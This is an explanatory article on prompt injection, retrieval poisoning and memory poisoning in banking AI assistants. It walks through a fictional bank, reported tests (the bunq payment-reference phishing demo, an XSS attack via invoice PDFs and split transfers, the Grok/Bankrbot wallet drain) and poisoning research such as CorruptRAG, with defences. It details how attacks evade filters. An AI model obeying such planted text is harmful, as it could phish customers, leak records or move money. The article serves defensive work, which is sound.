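# Prompt injection and memory poisoning in retrieval-augmented financial assistants

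## How a financial assistant works and why planted text can steer it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will process, and the model follows them instead of, or alongside, the instructions of the company that runs the software. In memory poisoning, a related attack, the attacker causes an assistant to save false or hostile content in the notes it keeps between conversations. Both attacks work on all kinds of chatbots. A financial assistant is a customer-facing AI system, run by a bank, broker, insurer or payment firm, that answers from retrieved data and may call tools. The attacks are more serious for these assistants because they may have access to people's money and records.

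Banks are now offering these assistants to ordinary customers. In Singapore, Trust Bank, DBS and OCBC are launching chatbots in their apps, and Trust Bank's lets customers ask about their card transactions in everyday language (Chee, *Singapore banks up AI game in apps with expenses tracking*, 2026). Visa planned to pilot an assistant that banks can add to their apps (PYMNTS, *Visa Readies Rollout of AI Financial Assistant for Banking Apps*, 2026).

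### The example bank

A fictional retail bank has an assistant in its app. Two of the bank's customers, A and B, have no connection to each other. The assistant draws on a document store of 50,000 passages taken from the bank's policies, product texts and research, and from files people have uploaded. It can access a transaction database that holds the date, amount, counterparty and reference line of every payment. It also saves information from conversations in a persistent memory for use in later ones. It has five tools, which it uses to list transactions, search policies, save a memory, send a message and create a payment.

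The harm such a system can do depends partly on how much it may do on its own. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that trade and pay, grades them from Level 0, which only advises, to Level 3, which manages money without anyone approving individual transactions. The example bank's assistant is at Level 1 if the bank allows only pre-approved kinds of payment within strict limits and has people approve the exceptions. The survey mostly covers Levels 2 and 3 and blockchain payments, so its warnings about irreversible transfers only partly apply to a retail bank.

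### One question, step by step

On 28 November customer A opens the app and types: "what did I spend this month?"

The app has already checked A's fingerprint and opened a session that carries A's customer number. The model had no part in this login. In the simplest build, the assistant's software connects to the bank's databases through a service account that can read every customer's rows, because the same software serves all customers.

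The software then looks for text that might help. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): searching a store for passages relevant to a question and giving them to the language model with the question. The search relies on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand of them, in such a way that texts on similar matters get lists pointing in similar directions. The bank computed one list for each of its 50,000 passages in advance. Now it computes one for A's question, $q$, and compares it with each passage $p$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

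$$\text{sim}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

The software keeps the highest-scoring passages, say five. For this question, they might explain how the app sorts card payments into categories, or when a pending payment counts as spent. The same search over A's persistent memory turns up a note from October saying that A leaves rent out of spending totals. The formula does not include who wrote a passage or whether it is true. A passage scores well if it resembles the question, so whoever writes it can raise its score by increasing that resemblance.

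The next step is to assemble the context, which is everything the model receives for this one answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a format for this called Harmony (OpenAI, 2025). A Harmony conversation is a series of messages, each starting with a marker and a role. The system role holds settings, the developer role holds the operator's instructions and the list of tools, the user role holds the question, the assistant role holds what the model writes, and the tool role holds what a tool returns. When instructions conflict, the roles take priority in that order, from system at the top to tool at the bottom. For A, the bank's rules and the five tool descriptions go in the developer message, and the question goes in the user message. Harmony has no role for retrieved passages or saved memories, so the bank's programmers must choose where to put them. If a programmer pastes them below the bank's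 rules in the developer message, they get the same rank as those rules.

The model still has no figures, so it makes a tool call, which is a request to run a function. It writes the function's name and arguments, in this case asking for the transactions from 1 to 28 November, and stops. The bank's software runs the query and appends the result, 43 rows, to the context as a tool message. The model then processes the whole sequence again. Each row has a date, an amount, a counterparty's name and a reference line. When someone pays A, that person chooses the words in the reference, so they are untrusted text, which means any text whose wording is controlled by someone other than the bank or the present customer.

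The model answers that A spent €1,260, excluding rent. A asks for subscriptions to be listed separately from now on. The model calls the tool that saves a memory, and the software stores a sentence recording this request under A's customer number. In December, the search will find that sentence and the software will paste it into a new context. Unless the bank stores provenance (a record of where the sentence came from and who could have written it), nobody will be able to tell it from a sentence that entered the memory store some other way.

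### Why instructions and data reach the model as one text

By the time the model answers, the bank's rules, A's question, five passages, an October note and 43 reference lines are all in a single sequence of tokens. The software that built the sequence had them in separate variables, but the model has only the role markers to distinguish them, and those markers are also tokens.

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a text, instead obeyed a command inside the text, even when the prompt warned it about such tricks. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. In SQL injection, a vulnerable program builds a database command by joining strings, such as a fixed query and the name a visitor typed into a web form. A visitor who types a quotation mark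 in the right place makes the database treat the name as finished and run the rest as a command. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the name separately, so the database treats the name as a value whatever characters it contains.

Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, with one parameter for the instruction and others for the data. By April 2023 he had added that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architectures of the time. One GPT-3 variant already accepted an instruction and an input separately, but commands in the input still worked on it. Separate parameters help little if the model receives their contents as a single sequence.

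In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix. A database engine processes instructions and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model only predicts the next token, so there is no such difference to enforce. He recommends marking off untrusted text because it can make an attack harder. But *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) states that delimiters and role labels "do not create a hard security boundary".

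Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how models internally represent role labels. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate which role a token belongs to. The training data was the same web text wrapped in each role's tags in turn, so the probes could learn only how the tags affect the activations. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening, where the style of the text outweighed its tags. Text from the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% when the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags.

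Text that sounds like a user but arrives inside a tool result is closer to a bank's situation. In one model, the probe rated such text 88% user and 9% tool. On this evidence, a payment reference worded like a customer's request would register mostly as one. Probes alone can only show a correlation with the model's later behavior. A rewording test gives better evidence that style has a causal effect. Removing the characteristic style from forged reasoning, while keeping the argument intact, cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%. The models in that test date from 2025, and newer ones may respect the labels more.

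Could enough training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that it cannot. Take a piece of text that is equally likely to be trusted or untrusted, and let $Z$ be the model's internal representation of it. The best possible guesser, seeing only $Z$, mistakes the source with probability

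$$P_e^{*}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_{Z\mid \text{trusted}},\,P_{Z\mid \text{untrusted}})\bigr)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions coincide and 1 if they never overlap. A word such as "you" occurs both in the bank's rules and in reference lines, and it enters the model as the same vector each time, so at the input the distance is below 1 and some error remains. The rest of the argument has two parts. Untrusted text feeds into the computation that picks tool calls, through attention, the operation by which these models mix information between positions. And a finite amount of training cannot certify a model's behaviour over the endless ways of encoding the same content. So nothing inside the shared processing can guarantee perfect prevention.

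The theorem depends heavily on the words "guarantee" and "perfect". The proof assumes the overlap for the deeper layers, where the model has already used position and context. The property that the theorem rules out is also an odd one for a bank. It requires tool calls, refusals and memory writes to depend only on the meaning of untrusted text and never on its encoding, and a model that obeyed every plainly worded planted command would satisfy it. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed. Its practical value is in the three designs it exempts. Two of them, separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text and attention that blocks one kind of text from influencing the other, require a different model. The third is a policy engine outside the model that decides whether a tool call goes ahead, which a bank can build even if it buys its model from someone else.

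### Four ways to attack with text

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in data that an application is likely to retrieve, and so can reach other people's sessions without access to them. Early discussion of prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the indirect attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, using web page text that was invisible to human visitors but steered the model reading the page. This kind of attack is the main reason a bank has to care who wrote the text its assistant retrieves.

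| Attack | What the attacker does | A case at the example bank |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Types instructions to the assistant to override those of its operator | A types that the bank's rules no longer apply and asks for B's balance |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in data that the assistant reads while serving someone else | A stranger sends A one cent with a reference line addressed to the assistant, and A's spending question brings it into the context |
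| Retrieval poisoning | Places text in the document store so that the search retrieves it and it changes the answer | An uploaded file gives a false overdraft fee in words close to the usual question, and B hears the wrong fee |
| Memory poisoning | Causes the assistant to save false or hostile content and use it later | A letter that A wants summarised leads the assistant to save a false account number for A's landlord, and the December rent goes there |

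The categories overlap. A poisoned passage that contains a command is also an indirect injection, but a passage can be poisoned without one. The false overdraft fee is only a statement, and the assistant that repeats it is doing what the bank built it to do. Memory poisoning often begins as an indirect injection. Mao and colleagues distinguish the two by how long they last: an injection acts in the current context, while a corrupted memory persists across sessions and may be hard to notice because behaviour shifts gradually. At the example bank, the landlord's false account number is still in the store after the conversation ends and the letter is gone.

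The term "prompt injection" is also used in different ways. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, uses it only for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and calls it jailbreaking when a user persuades a model to break its own rules. Research papers commonly use the term more broadly, to cover both direct and indirect forms. Willison's distinction still matters to a bank, because in the direct case the attacker is a logged-in customer and the bank knows the name on the account, while in the indirect case that customer is the victim and the attacker may never have opened the app.

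### The assistant as a confused deputy

Computer security had a name for part of this problem decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Hardy, describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a commercial time-sharing system. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, and the billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

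The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program like this that is tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. The example bank's assistant is in the same position because A's login entitles it to A's records, while the service account can open everyone's. If a planted line leads the model to request B's transactions, the request reaches the database under the service account, which is allowed to read them.

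Hardy notes that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when somebody later added the permission. Assistants can go wrong the same way. An assistant that only searches policies can do limited harm, but adding the payment tool lets it do more, even though the search code hasn't changed.

His remedy was the capability, a handle that both names a resource and carries the permission to use it. A transaction tool that holds a handle only to A's account cannot fetch B's rows, whatever the model writes. This prevents the theft of B's records, but it does much less to stop planted text from triggering a payment out of A's own account, because A's authority covers that payment. David C thinks the older kind of confused deputy can be fixed but a language model is "inherently confusable". He wants designers to assume that an attacker who controls the text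 could do whatever direct access to the tools would allow, and to decide which tools to connect on that basis.

### What attackers want, and what they need for it

An attacker who targets a bank's assistant may want money, credentials, personal data or altered advice. The most direct way to get money is through the assistant's payment tool. To get credentials, the attacker can have the hijacked assistant ask the customer for them. Greshake and colleagues foresaw models that present scam sites as trustworthy or request account details, and a customer has more reason to believe the bank's own app than an email from a stranger. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes scenarios in which a customer-service assistant reveals other users' transaction histories, or misleading context in news feeds or analyst reports triggers bad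 buy and sell orders, but it reports no actual incidents of either. In the trading scenario, the attacker can profit by holding the right position in the market, without access to the victim's account.

Willison lists three conditions for data theft. The system must have access to private data, take in untrusted text, and have some way to send data out. When all three hold, he argues, an attacker can easily trick the system into fetching the data and handing it over. The example bank meets all three while answering A's question about spending. The transaction list is private, its reference lines are untrusted, and the message tool can send data out. Willison also counts any link that the user might click and any image that the app loads from an outside address as ways out, because the address itself can contain the stolen data. The payment tool is another, since a one-cent transfer has a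 reference field that the recipient will read.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents the data theft. In the product flaws that Willison collected, vendors mostly closed the channel through which data could leave, usually promptly. A bank can hardly remove private data from an assistant meant to discuss it, and outsiders will keep writing payment references, so the bank has the most freedom to restrict the outgoing channels. Doing so protects against data theft but little else. A fraudulent payment requires untrusted text and a payment tool, while altered advice requires only the text. If a planted passage praises a fund and A buys it on the assistant's advice, no data has left the bank and the model has not called any tool that could move money.

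## Finding every field that outsiders can write to

When Customer A asked about November spending, 43 reference lines entered the assistant's context, many of them written by other people. To know how exposed its assistant is, a bank needs a list of every field that outsiders can write to, including those its designers never thought of as input.

### Making the list

The best place to start is the model's context. The bank's engineers can run the few dozen questions that customers ask most often on a test account, save everything the model receives, and trace each piece of text back to the form, file or message where someone typed it. This finds only the fields that contained something during the test, so the engineers also have to read the definition of each tool's output. A tool that returns whole database rows may include a note field that nobody has used for years but that an attacker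 could fill in.

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) lists several fields that a bank's assistant may read: payment references, merchant data, support messages, uploaded documents, emails and staff notes on customers. For each field, the engineers should record who controls the wording, what it costs to write to the field, its length and character limits, and what the model can access when it reads the text.

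The person who submits a text often did not write it. For example, a customer may upload an invoice that a supplier wrote. The example bank's assistant cannot browse the web, but it can still receive text from a web page if an analyst pastes a paragraph into a research note, which then looks like the bank's own work. Solved support tickets can bring in outside text in the same way if the bank adds them to the document store as help text. The engineers also need to check the text that the model receives, because a PDF can contain white words on a white background, which a customer would not see when checking an invoice before uploading it.

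Length and character limits give an assistant less protection than they appear to. SEPA, the euro payment system, allows 140 characters in a payment reference and forbids some symbols, including the angle brackets that web code needs. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how testers got around both limits by splitting their text across two one-cent transfers and spelling out the forbidden symbols in words, leaving the model to put everything back together. Older banking software would have displayed those words unchanged. Ten one-cent transfers can carry 1,400 characters, so the limit on each payment matters less than the number of payments that one question brings into the assistant's context.

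In the simplest build, the model gets all five tools on every question, and the service account behind them can read every customer's rows, so the reach of every field is "everything". The last column of the table below lists only the tools the customer's task needs and the data that sits beside the text, since the bank cannot remove those without losing the feature. SEPA sets the limits on payment references, and the example bank sets the others.

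| Field | Who controls the wording | Cost to write | Length and characters | Data beside it, and tools the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment reference | Anyone who knows A's account number | One cent | 140 per payment, restricted symbols | A's transactions; listing tool |
| Payee name | The other account holder, or whoever wrote the invoice that A copies it from | An account in that name, or an invoice | 70, letters and common punctuation | A's transactions and payees; listing and payment tools |
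| Merchant data | The shop | A merchant account and a sale to A | 25, letters and digits | A's transactions; listing tool |
| Uploaded invoice | The supplier, or someone posing as one | An email with an attachment | 20 pages, any characters, hidden text possible | The payment details; payment tool |
| Email that A pastes in | The sender | Almost nothing | 10,000, any characters | Whatever A asks about; often the message tool |
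| Support ticket reused as help text | Any customer, or anyone who writes to the support address | Almost nothing | 5,000, any characters | Policy passages; search tool |
| Web page quoted in research | The site's owner, and people who comment there | A cheap domain, or a comment | No limit, hidden text possible | Research passages; search tool |
| Market news quoted in research | The publisher, or a company that issues a press release | Up to the price of a press release | Several pages, any characters | Research passages; search tool |

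Payment references stand out because the attacker can choose the victim, who does not have to open, upload or accept anything. An invoice has to be uploaded by the customer, but this happens just when the customer wants to pay somebody, so a request to create a payment looks normal. The attacker cannot choose who will read text in tickets, web pages and news, but a single passage may reach many customers.

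### The two-cent transfer at bunq

Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI assistants. In April 2026 they published a test of Finn, the assistant at bunq, a Dutch online bank with more than 20 million customers. bunq (2025) said in a press release that Finn had answered millions of queries in two years.

In the test, the attacker only sent the victim €0.02 with a prepared text in the description field. The attack needed no malware and no access to the victim's phone. When the victim later asked the assistant a routine question about recent transactions, the software fetched the records, including the attacker's transfer, and put them in the assistant's context. The assistant then showed the victim a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

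The message appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention real transactions, because the assistant writing it could see the customer's account. The attack works even if the assistant has no payment tool and can only read and answer.

bunq already had guardrails, and they did not prevent it. According to Vissers and Van hamme, a crude injection is easy to catch, but they had written theirs to blend in with ordinary transaction data, without any of the usual phrases about ignoring earlier instructions. Read alone, the description did not look hostile. That is a difficulty for any filter that judges one field at a time, including guard models, the separate classifiers that label text as an attack or as harmless.

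The evidence is one controlled demonstration. Blue41 gives no success rate, so we can't tell how often the text worked. It also sells the kind of monitoring that its account ends up arguing for. Another version of the page, which doesn't name bunq, gives the sum as one cent in a caption and two cents in the steps, but the difference doesn't affect how the attack works. bunq does not appear to have commented publicly on the test, so the details come only from Blue41. Blue41 says that it and the bank checked the repairs together and found that they resolved the problem.

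### Hostile script in a business bank's chat window

Positive Security found a different weakness at its own business bank, which it does not name. A tester asked the bank's new assistant to add a beneficiary and gave an HTML image tag as the name. The chat window tried to display the image. Something blocked the best-known way of attaching a script to an image, but a less common way worked. The tester had a script running within two minutes of starting to use the chatbot.

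This is cross-site scripting (XSS), a web attack much older than language models, in which an attacker gets code to run inside a page that belongs to someone else. The browser treats the code as part of the bank's site. At this bank the attack ran as follows:

1. The model repeats the attacker's text in its answer.
2. The chat window inserts the answer into the page without escaping it. Escaping replaces symbols such as angle brackets with codes that the browser only displays. Without it, the browser reads the text as markup and runs the attached script, with no click from the customer.
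3. That short script loads a longer one from the attacker's server. A content security policy is a list, sent by a website, of the places from which the browser may load code and to which it may connect. The bank had no policy that stopped this step.
4. The longer script sends requests to the bank in the customer's logged-in session and passes the results to the attacker.

In the demonstration, the script fetched only the user's email address. Positive Security says multi-factor authentication, such as a code from the customer's phone, was the only remaining barrier to emptying the account. The model is not involved in the last two steps. The script acts directly in the customer's session, so a confirmation step that covers only payments the assistant proposes would not have stopped it.

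The symbols sometimes came out escaped, more often when the hostile text was complicated, and starting with a simple image seemed to make escaping less likely. If the page's own code had been escaping every answer, the wording would have made no difference. Probably the model sometimes escaped the symbols itself and the bank had no other safeguard, which may explain why the weakness had survived.

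Up to this point, an attacker would have had to persuade a customer to paste the text into the chat. Positive Security next tried two ways for an outsider to deliver it.

The first was an invoice PDF with the script and some instructions in white text. The script ran when the customer uploaded the PDF and asked the assistant to add the beneficiary named in it. The instructions were worded as a request to verify an unusual name in full, which gave the model a reason to repeat it. A blunt command to include the name triggered the bank's safeguards more easily.

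The other route was the pair of one-cent transfers. The testers were using a live bank and their company's real account, and they did not want to send many suspicious payments, so they repeated some of the instructions in the customer's own question. The video therefore shows that text from two payment references could reach the model, that the model could join and decode it, and that the chat window would run the result. Unlike the PDF demonstration, it does not show that the planted text is enough by itself when a customer asks an ordinary question, although the write-up's summary says that asking for the month's transactions can set off the attack. The bunq test makes that claim plausible, because a payment description there did steer the answer to a routine question, but that test involved another assistant, and the attacker wanted a message, not a working script.

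Positive Security reported the weakness on 13 July 2026 and, having heard nothing, wrote again early in the afternoon of 15 July. The bank acknowledged the report nine minutes later and said the same afternoon that the issue should be fixed. In a quick retest, the assistant's answers now seemed always to be escaped. The bank had at first classed the finding as affecting only the user's own session and unable to harm other customers. This was wrong because people other than customers could also put text in front of the assistant, as a list of writable fields would have shown.

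The bank's system automatically forwarded one of the testers' conversations to a human agent. If the agent's screen also rendered the markup, the script would have run in the bank's internal software, but the testers did not check this.

Positive Security sells security testing, so it too gains from such findings. The weakness is ordinary, and other chatbots have had it. *Yellow.ai’s Own Chatbot Got Tricked Into Generating Malicious Code, Reports* (Willing, 2025) describes a similar flaw at Yellow.ai, which makes customer-service bots. The company replied that the flaw affected only an experimental demo on its website.

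### The first repairs

The easiest fix, and Blue41's first recommendation, is to stop passing the model fields it does not need. To answer A's question about spending, the model needs only dates, amounts and categories, so the reference lines can stay in the database. The bank's software could even add up the totals itself. If the two banks had done this, a hostile reference in a transfer would not have affected the answer to a spending question.

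Some questions depend on the payment reference. If a user asks which payment was for the boiler, ordinary code can search the references for "boiler" and give the model only the date and amount of the match. The app can then display the reference from the database beside the answer. Names are harder to leave out because a list of payments is not much use without them. The software could give the model a number for each payee and fill in the names after the model has finished. These methods don't help when the task is to read an invoice, because the model needs the invoice's text.

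The code that draws the chat window must escape every answer. Many chat windows also convert Markdown, a simple notation for bold type, links and images, into HTML. A bank can allow bold type and lists and refuse the rest. The screens where support staff read the same conversations need the same treatment. A strict content security policy adds a second barrier in case a programmer forgets to escape something. Escaping would have stopped the script by either route at Positive Security's bank, but it would not have stopped the message at bunq, which needed only ordinary words.

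For that kind of message, restricting links helps more. The chat window can make an address clickable only if the address is on the bank's own list. A stricter design lets the model choose only from a fixed set of screens in the app, and the software supplies the address. The window should also refuse to load images from outside, since they are one of the ways Willison warned that data could be sent out. The assistant could still show a phone number to call or ask the customer to type a password into the chat. Blue41 therefore wants additional controls on requests for credentials as well as on links, but none of the three repairs stops the assistant from making plain false statements.

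### What criminals have done so far

Both bank tests were demonstrations by researchers. Criminals have stolen money through prompt injection at least once, from a cryptocurrency wallet. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the stolen tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker posted a message in Morse code on the social network X. In CryptoSlate's reconstruction, *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the chatbot Grok translated the message into English in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, a bot that can move funds. Bankrbot processed the reply as a command and sent the tokens. The original post is gone, so accounts of its wording are second-hand.

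The bot's developer said that an earlier version had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but that the rewritten version lacked the safeguard. The team has since added a stricter block, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The output of other AI systems therefore belongs on a bank's list of fields that outsiders can write to. The bank's engineers also have to repeat the inventory each time the software changes, because a new release can reopen a field that an old one had closed.

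Criminals are also planting instructions on web pages, with less apparent success. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* documents two live campaigns. In one, a fake documentation page told AI coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The attackers put the instruction in off-screen text and in metadata meant for search engines. SC Media adds that related sites carried requests for small payments for things such as market analyses, which makes the method relevant to the market-news row of the table. Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit and ran it on the page with 26 models, four of which made the payment. The agent ran in a sandbox with no real money, although Zscaler calls the result "measurable real-world impact". The attacker's wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the amount the page requested,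 so they are not evidence that a real agent followed the instruction.

The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told models to treat the fake site as the official one. Two of the 26 models rated the fake site legitimate, each in a different set-up. None did when the researchers also supplied the real site for comparison.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports more pages of this kind. One tried to make an agent sign its user up for a paid plan. Another, a scam advertisement, contained 24 separate attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. The team knew of no confirmed case of such an attempt working on a live advertising checker.

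Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* found sellers on closed criminal forums offering tools that hide instructions in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, from about $150 a month. The buyer of such a tool no longer needs to know how to put hidden text in an invoice. Some of the products may not work, though. In one PDF, the instruction was in a part of the file that an assistant might never process. Proofpoint also notes that most reports of prompt injection still come from researchers.

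Google tried to measure how common planted instructions are by scanning Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Most of what it found was pranks, advice to AI summarisers, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but they were unsophisticated. However, Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling.

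Google's scan started from well-known phrases, so it would probably have missed text written to blend in, like the description in the bunq test. It also covered only public pages. Payment references, invoices and support tickets are not in any public archive, so only the banks that hold them can search them for attacks.

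## Protecting the document store against planted documents

A false passage in the shared document store can reach every customer who asks a question that matches it, whereas a hostile payment reference reaches only the customer who received the payment.

### Retrieval and persuasion

A planted passage has to meet two conditions to change an answer. The search must rank it among the few passages that the software gives to the model, and the model must then prefer its claim to whatever the genuine passages state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, design their attack around these conditions. Leaving aside cases where the model would have given the false answer anyway, the attacker's chance of success is

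$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{adopted}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

Suppose the example bank lets customers withdraw early from a one-year deposit if they give up 90 days' interest. An attacker plants a passage stating that early withdrawal is free for anyone who first calls a phone number that the attacker answers. Customer B asks what it costs to withdraw early, and the software keeps the three highest-scoring passages. The scores below are invented.

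| Passage | Similarity to B's question | Rank before the attack | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: early withdrawal is free after a phone call | 0.91 | – | 1 |
| Product terms: early withdrawal costs 90 days' interest | 0.82 | 1 | 2 |
| Help page: where to find deposits in the app | 0.76 | 2 | 3 |
| FAQ entry repeating the 90-day rule | 0.73 | 3 | 4, dropped |

The planted passage ranks first because it opens with a close copy of the question customers usually ask, which makes it more similar to the query than most other texts. It also pushes the FAQ entry out of the results. The model now has one passage with the true rule, one with the false rule and one that doesn't help. Which rule the model gives B depends on how the planted text is worded.

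### From five planted texts to one

The early attack *PoisonedRAG* (2024) relied on planting several texts for each target question. With five per question in a store of 2,681,468 clean passages, it produced the false answer 97% of the time. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. If a system gives the model five passages, the planted texts can take all five places, leaving no passage with the true answer.

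Zhang and colleagues thought planting so many texts was unrealistic, since it takes more effort and is easier to notice. When they limited PoisonedRAG to one text per question, its success rate on Natural Questions fell to between 52% and 69%, depending on the model. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, also uses one text, which mentions the correct answer, calls it outdated and presents the false answer as the latest finding. The genuine passages then look like the outdated sources it describes. CorruptRAG succeeded 84% to 98% of the time across three sets of questions and four models. In one version, a language model rewrites the planted text as ordinary prose so that it can also affect related questions.

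CorruptRAG texts contain no instructions to the model, so defences that look for instructions mostly miss them. When Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to detect attacks, it caught 95% of those with an explicit command but only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts, and it wrongly flagged a fifth of the harmless cases. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 91%. Supplying additional correct passages lowered it further, but only to 80%.

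In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) plant documents that give a false account of why an answer is outdated, instead of just claiming that it is. The documents describe invented events that changed the answer and list authorities that supposedly accept the new one. The attack succeeded 61% to 91% of the time. However, the models were small and the document stores were tiny, with 115 to 127 clean passages for Natural Questions and 9,139 in the largest. The method would suit an attack on a bank's store, where notices that a fee or rule has changed are routine.

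Other attacks target many questions at once. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 100 texts against sets of 500 to 2,000 questions and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attack sorts the questions into groups of similar meaning and roughly equal size, with about 20 questions per group in the largest set. It then adjusts one text per group until its embedding is close to those of all the questions in the group. The attacker has the same goal for every question, such as adding a malicious link to the answer or making the assistant refuse to help. The attacker needs the embedding model to adjust the texts. Geng and colleagues consider this realistic because many good embedding models are public, so a bank that uses a private model makes the attack harder. But bank customers ask about a narrow range of subjects, which should make their questions easier to group.

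*PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to know the question in advance. The attacker adds text to the end of whatever the customer types. This text steers the search towards a few planted passages and tells the model to answer the attacker's question instead. Average success was 98.1%, compared with 92% for PoisonedRAG and 46% for the added text without planted passages. But the test counts any reply containing the attacker's answer as a success, even when that answer is unrelated to the customer's question, and a customer would often notice the mismatch. The attacker also has to control the path between the customer and the search, for example through a compromised plugin or proxy. An intruder with that access at a bank could already read customers' questions, so planted documents would be only part of the problem.

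### One model in four designs

Most of these attacks targeted systems that search once and then answer. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) varied the system while keeping the model, GPT-5-mini, and the planted texts the same. The test used 921 questions from the Natural Questions dataset for which a search of the clean store returned at least one correct passage in its top ten. Each question had one planted document.

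The simplest design searches once and answers from ten passages. An agent design lets the model search any number of times and open individual documents. In the debate design, MADAM-RAG, ten copies of the model each read one passage and argue over several rounds before another model call writes the answer. A recursive language model receives every passage from each article that appears in a broad search, typically about 2,600 passages, and writes code to inspect and compare them.

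Korn tested each design on a clean store, on a store with a plainly worded false passage, and on a store with the prose version of CorruptRAG. A language model graded the 11,052 answers, and its grades matched human grades on 86.5% of a sample. The success rates below cover only questions that the design answered correctly on the clean store.

| Design | Correct on the clean store | Success of a plain false passage | Success of CorruptRAG |
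|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 92.0% | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Recursive language model | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Korn also measured the effects of retrieval and persuasion separately. In the single-search design, the plain false passage reached the top ten for about 61.5% of questions, and the model adopted it in 52.1% of those cases. The product of these rates is 32%, close to the 32.8% that Korn measured over the full set. CorruptRAG's text reached the top ten almost every time. Its advantage over the plain passage was 50 percentage points, of which 32 came from more persuasive wording and 18 from better retrieval. In the agent design, wording accounted for 30 of 35 points. The agent repeated the attack's language about outdated sources in 63% of its wrong answers, compared with 34% for the single search.

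The debate design gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions on the clean store. In most of these cases it offered several possibilities without choosing one, and in the rest it said it did not know. Such a system would probably not be suitable for a bank's customers. The result doesn't rule out debate in general, because Korn's version differed from the original in its models and in what the debaters saw of one another's replies.

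The recursive design resisted the attacks best, but the experiment does not show why. The planted document was one passage among about 2,600 instead of one among ten, so it may have been diluted. The design also writes code to compare passages, which may have helped. It typically took 79.5 seconds to answer, compared with 6.4 for the single search and 11.0 for the agent. Few customers will wait over a minute to learn a fee, so the agent is the more practical choice, though CorruptRAG still succeeded against it on more than two in five questions. None of the attacks was adapted to a particular design, and an attacker who knew the design might do better.

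The results for the plain false passage also matter to banks that are not under attack. Korn uses that passage to represent ordinary errors, such as an outdated document that contradicts the current one. A bank creates this kind of error when it changes its fees and forgets to remove an old price list.

### Who can write to a bank's store

These experiments use encyclopedia questions and begin after the attacker has added a document. Lu and colleagues explicitly leave open whether real systems would allow that. The success rates therefore measure how much damage a planted document can do, but not how likely anyone is to plant one. Relatively few people can edit a bank's product terms, unlike Wikipedia, which anyone can edit.

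Staff have the most direct access. A dishonest employee or a criminal with an employee's stolen password could change a policy text. Suppliers can write to the store if the bank imports their research, market data or insurance terms, especially through an automatic feed that nobody reads. Customers can write to it if the bank indexes their uploads for everyone. Text can also enter through reused support tickets and quoted web pages, which are already on the bank's list of writable fields.

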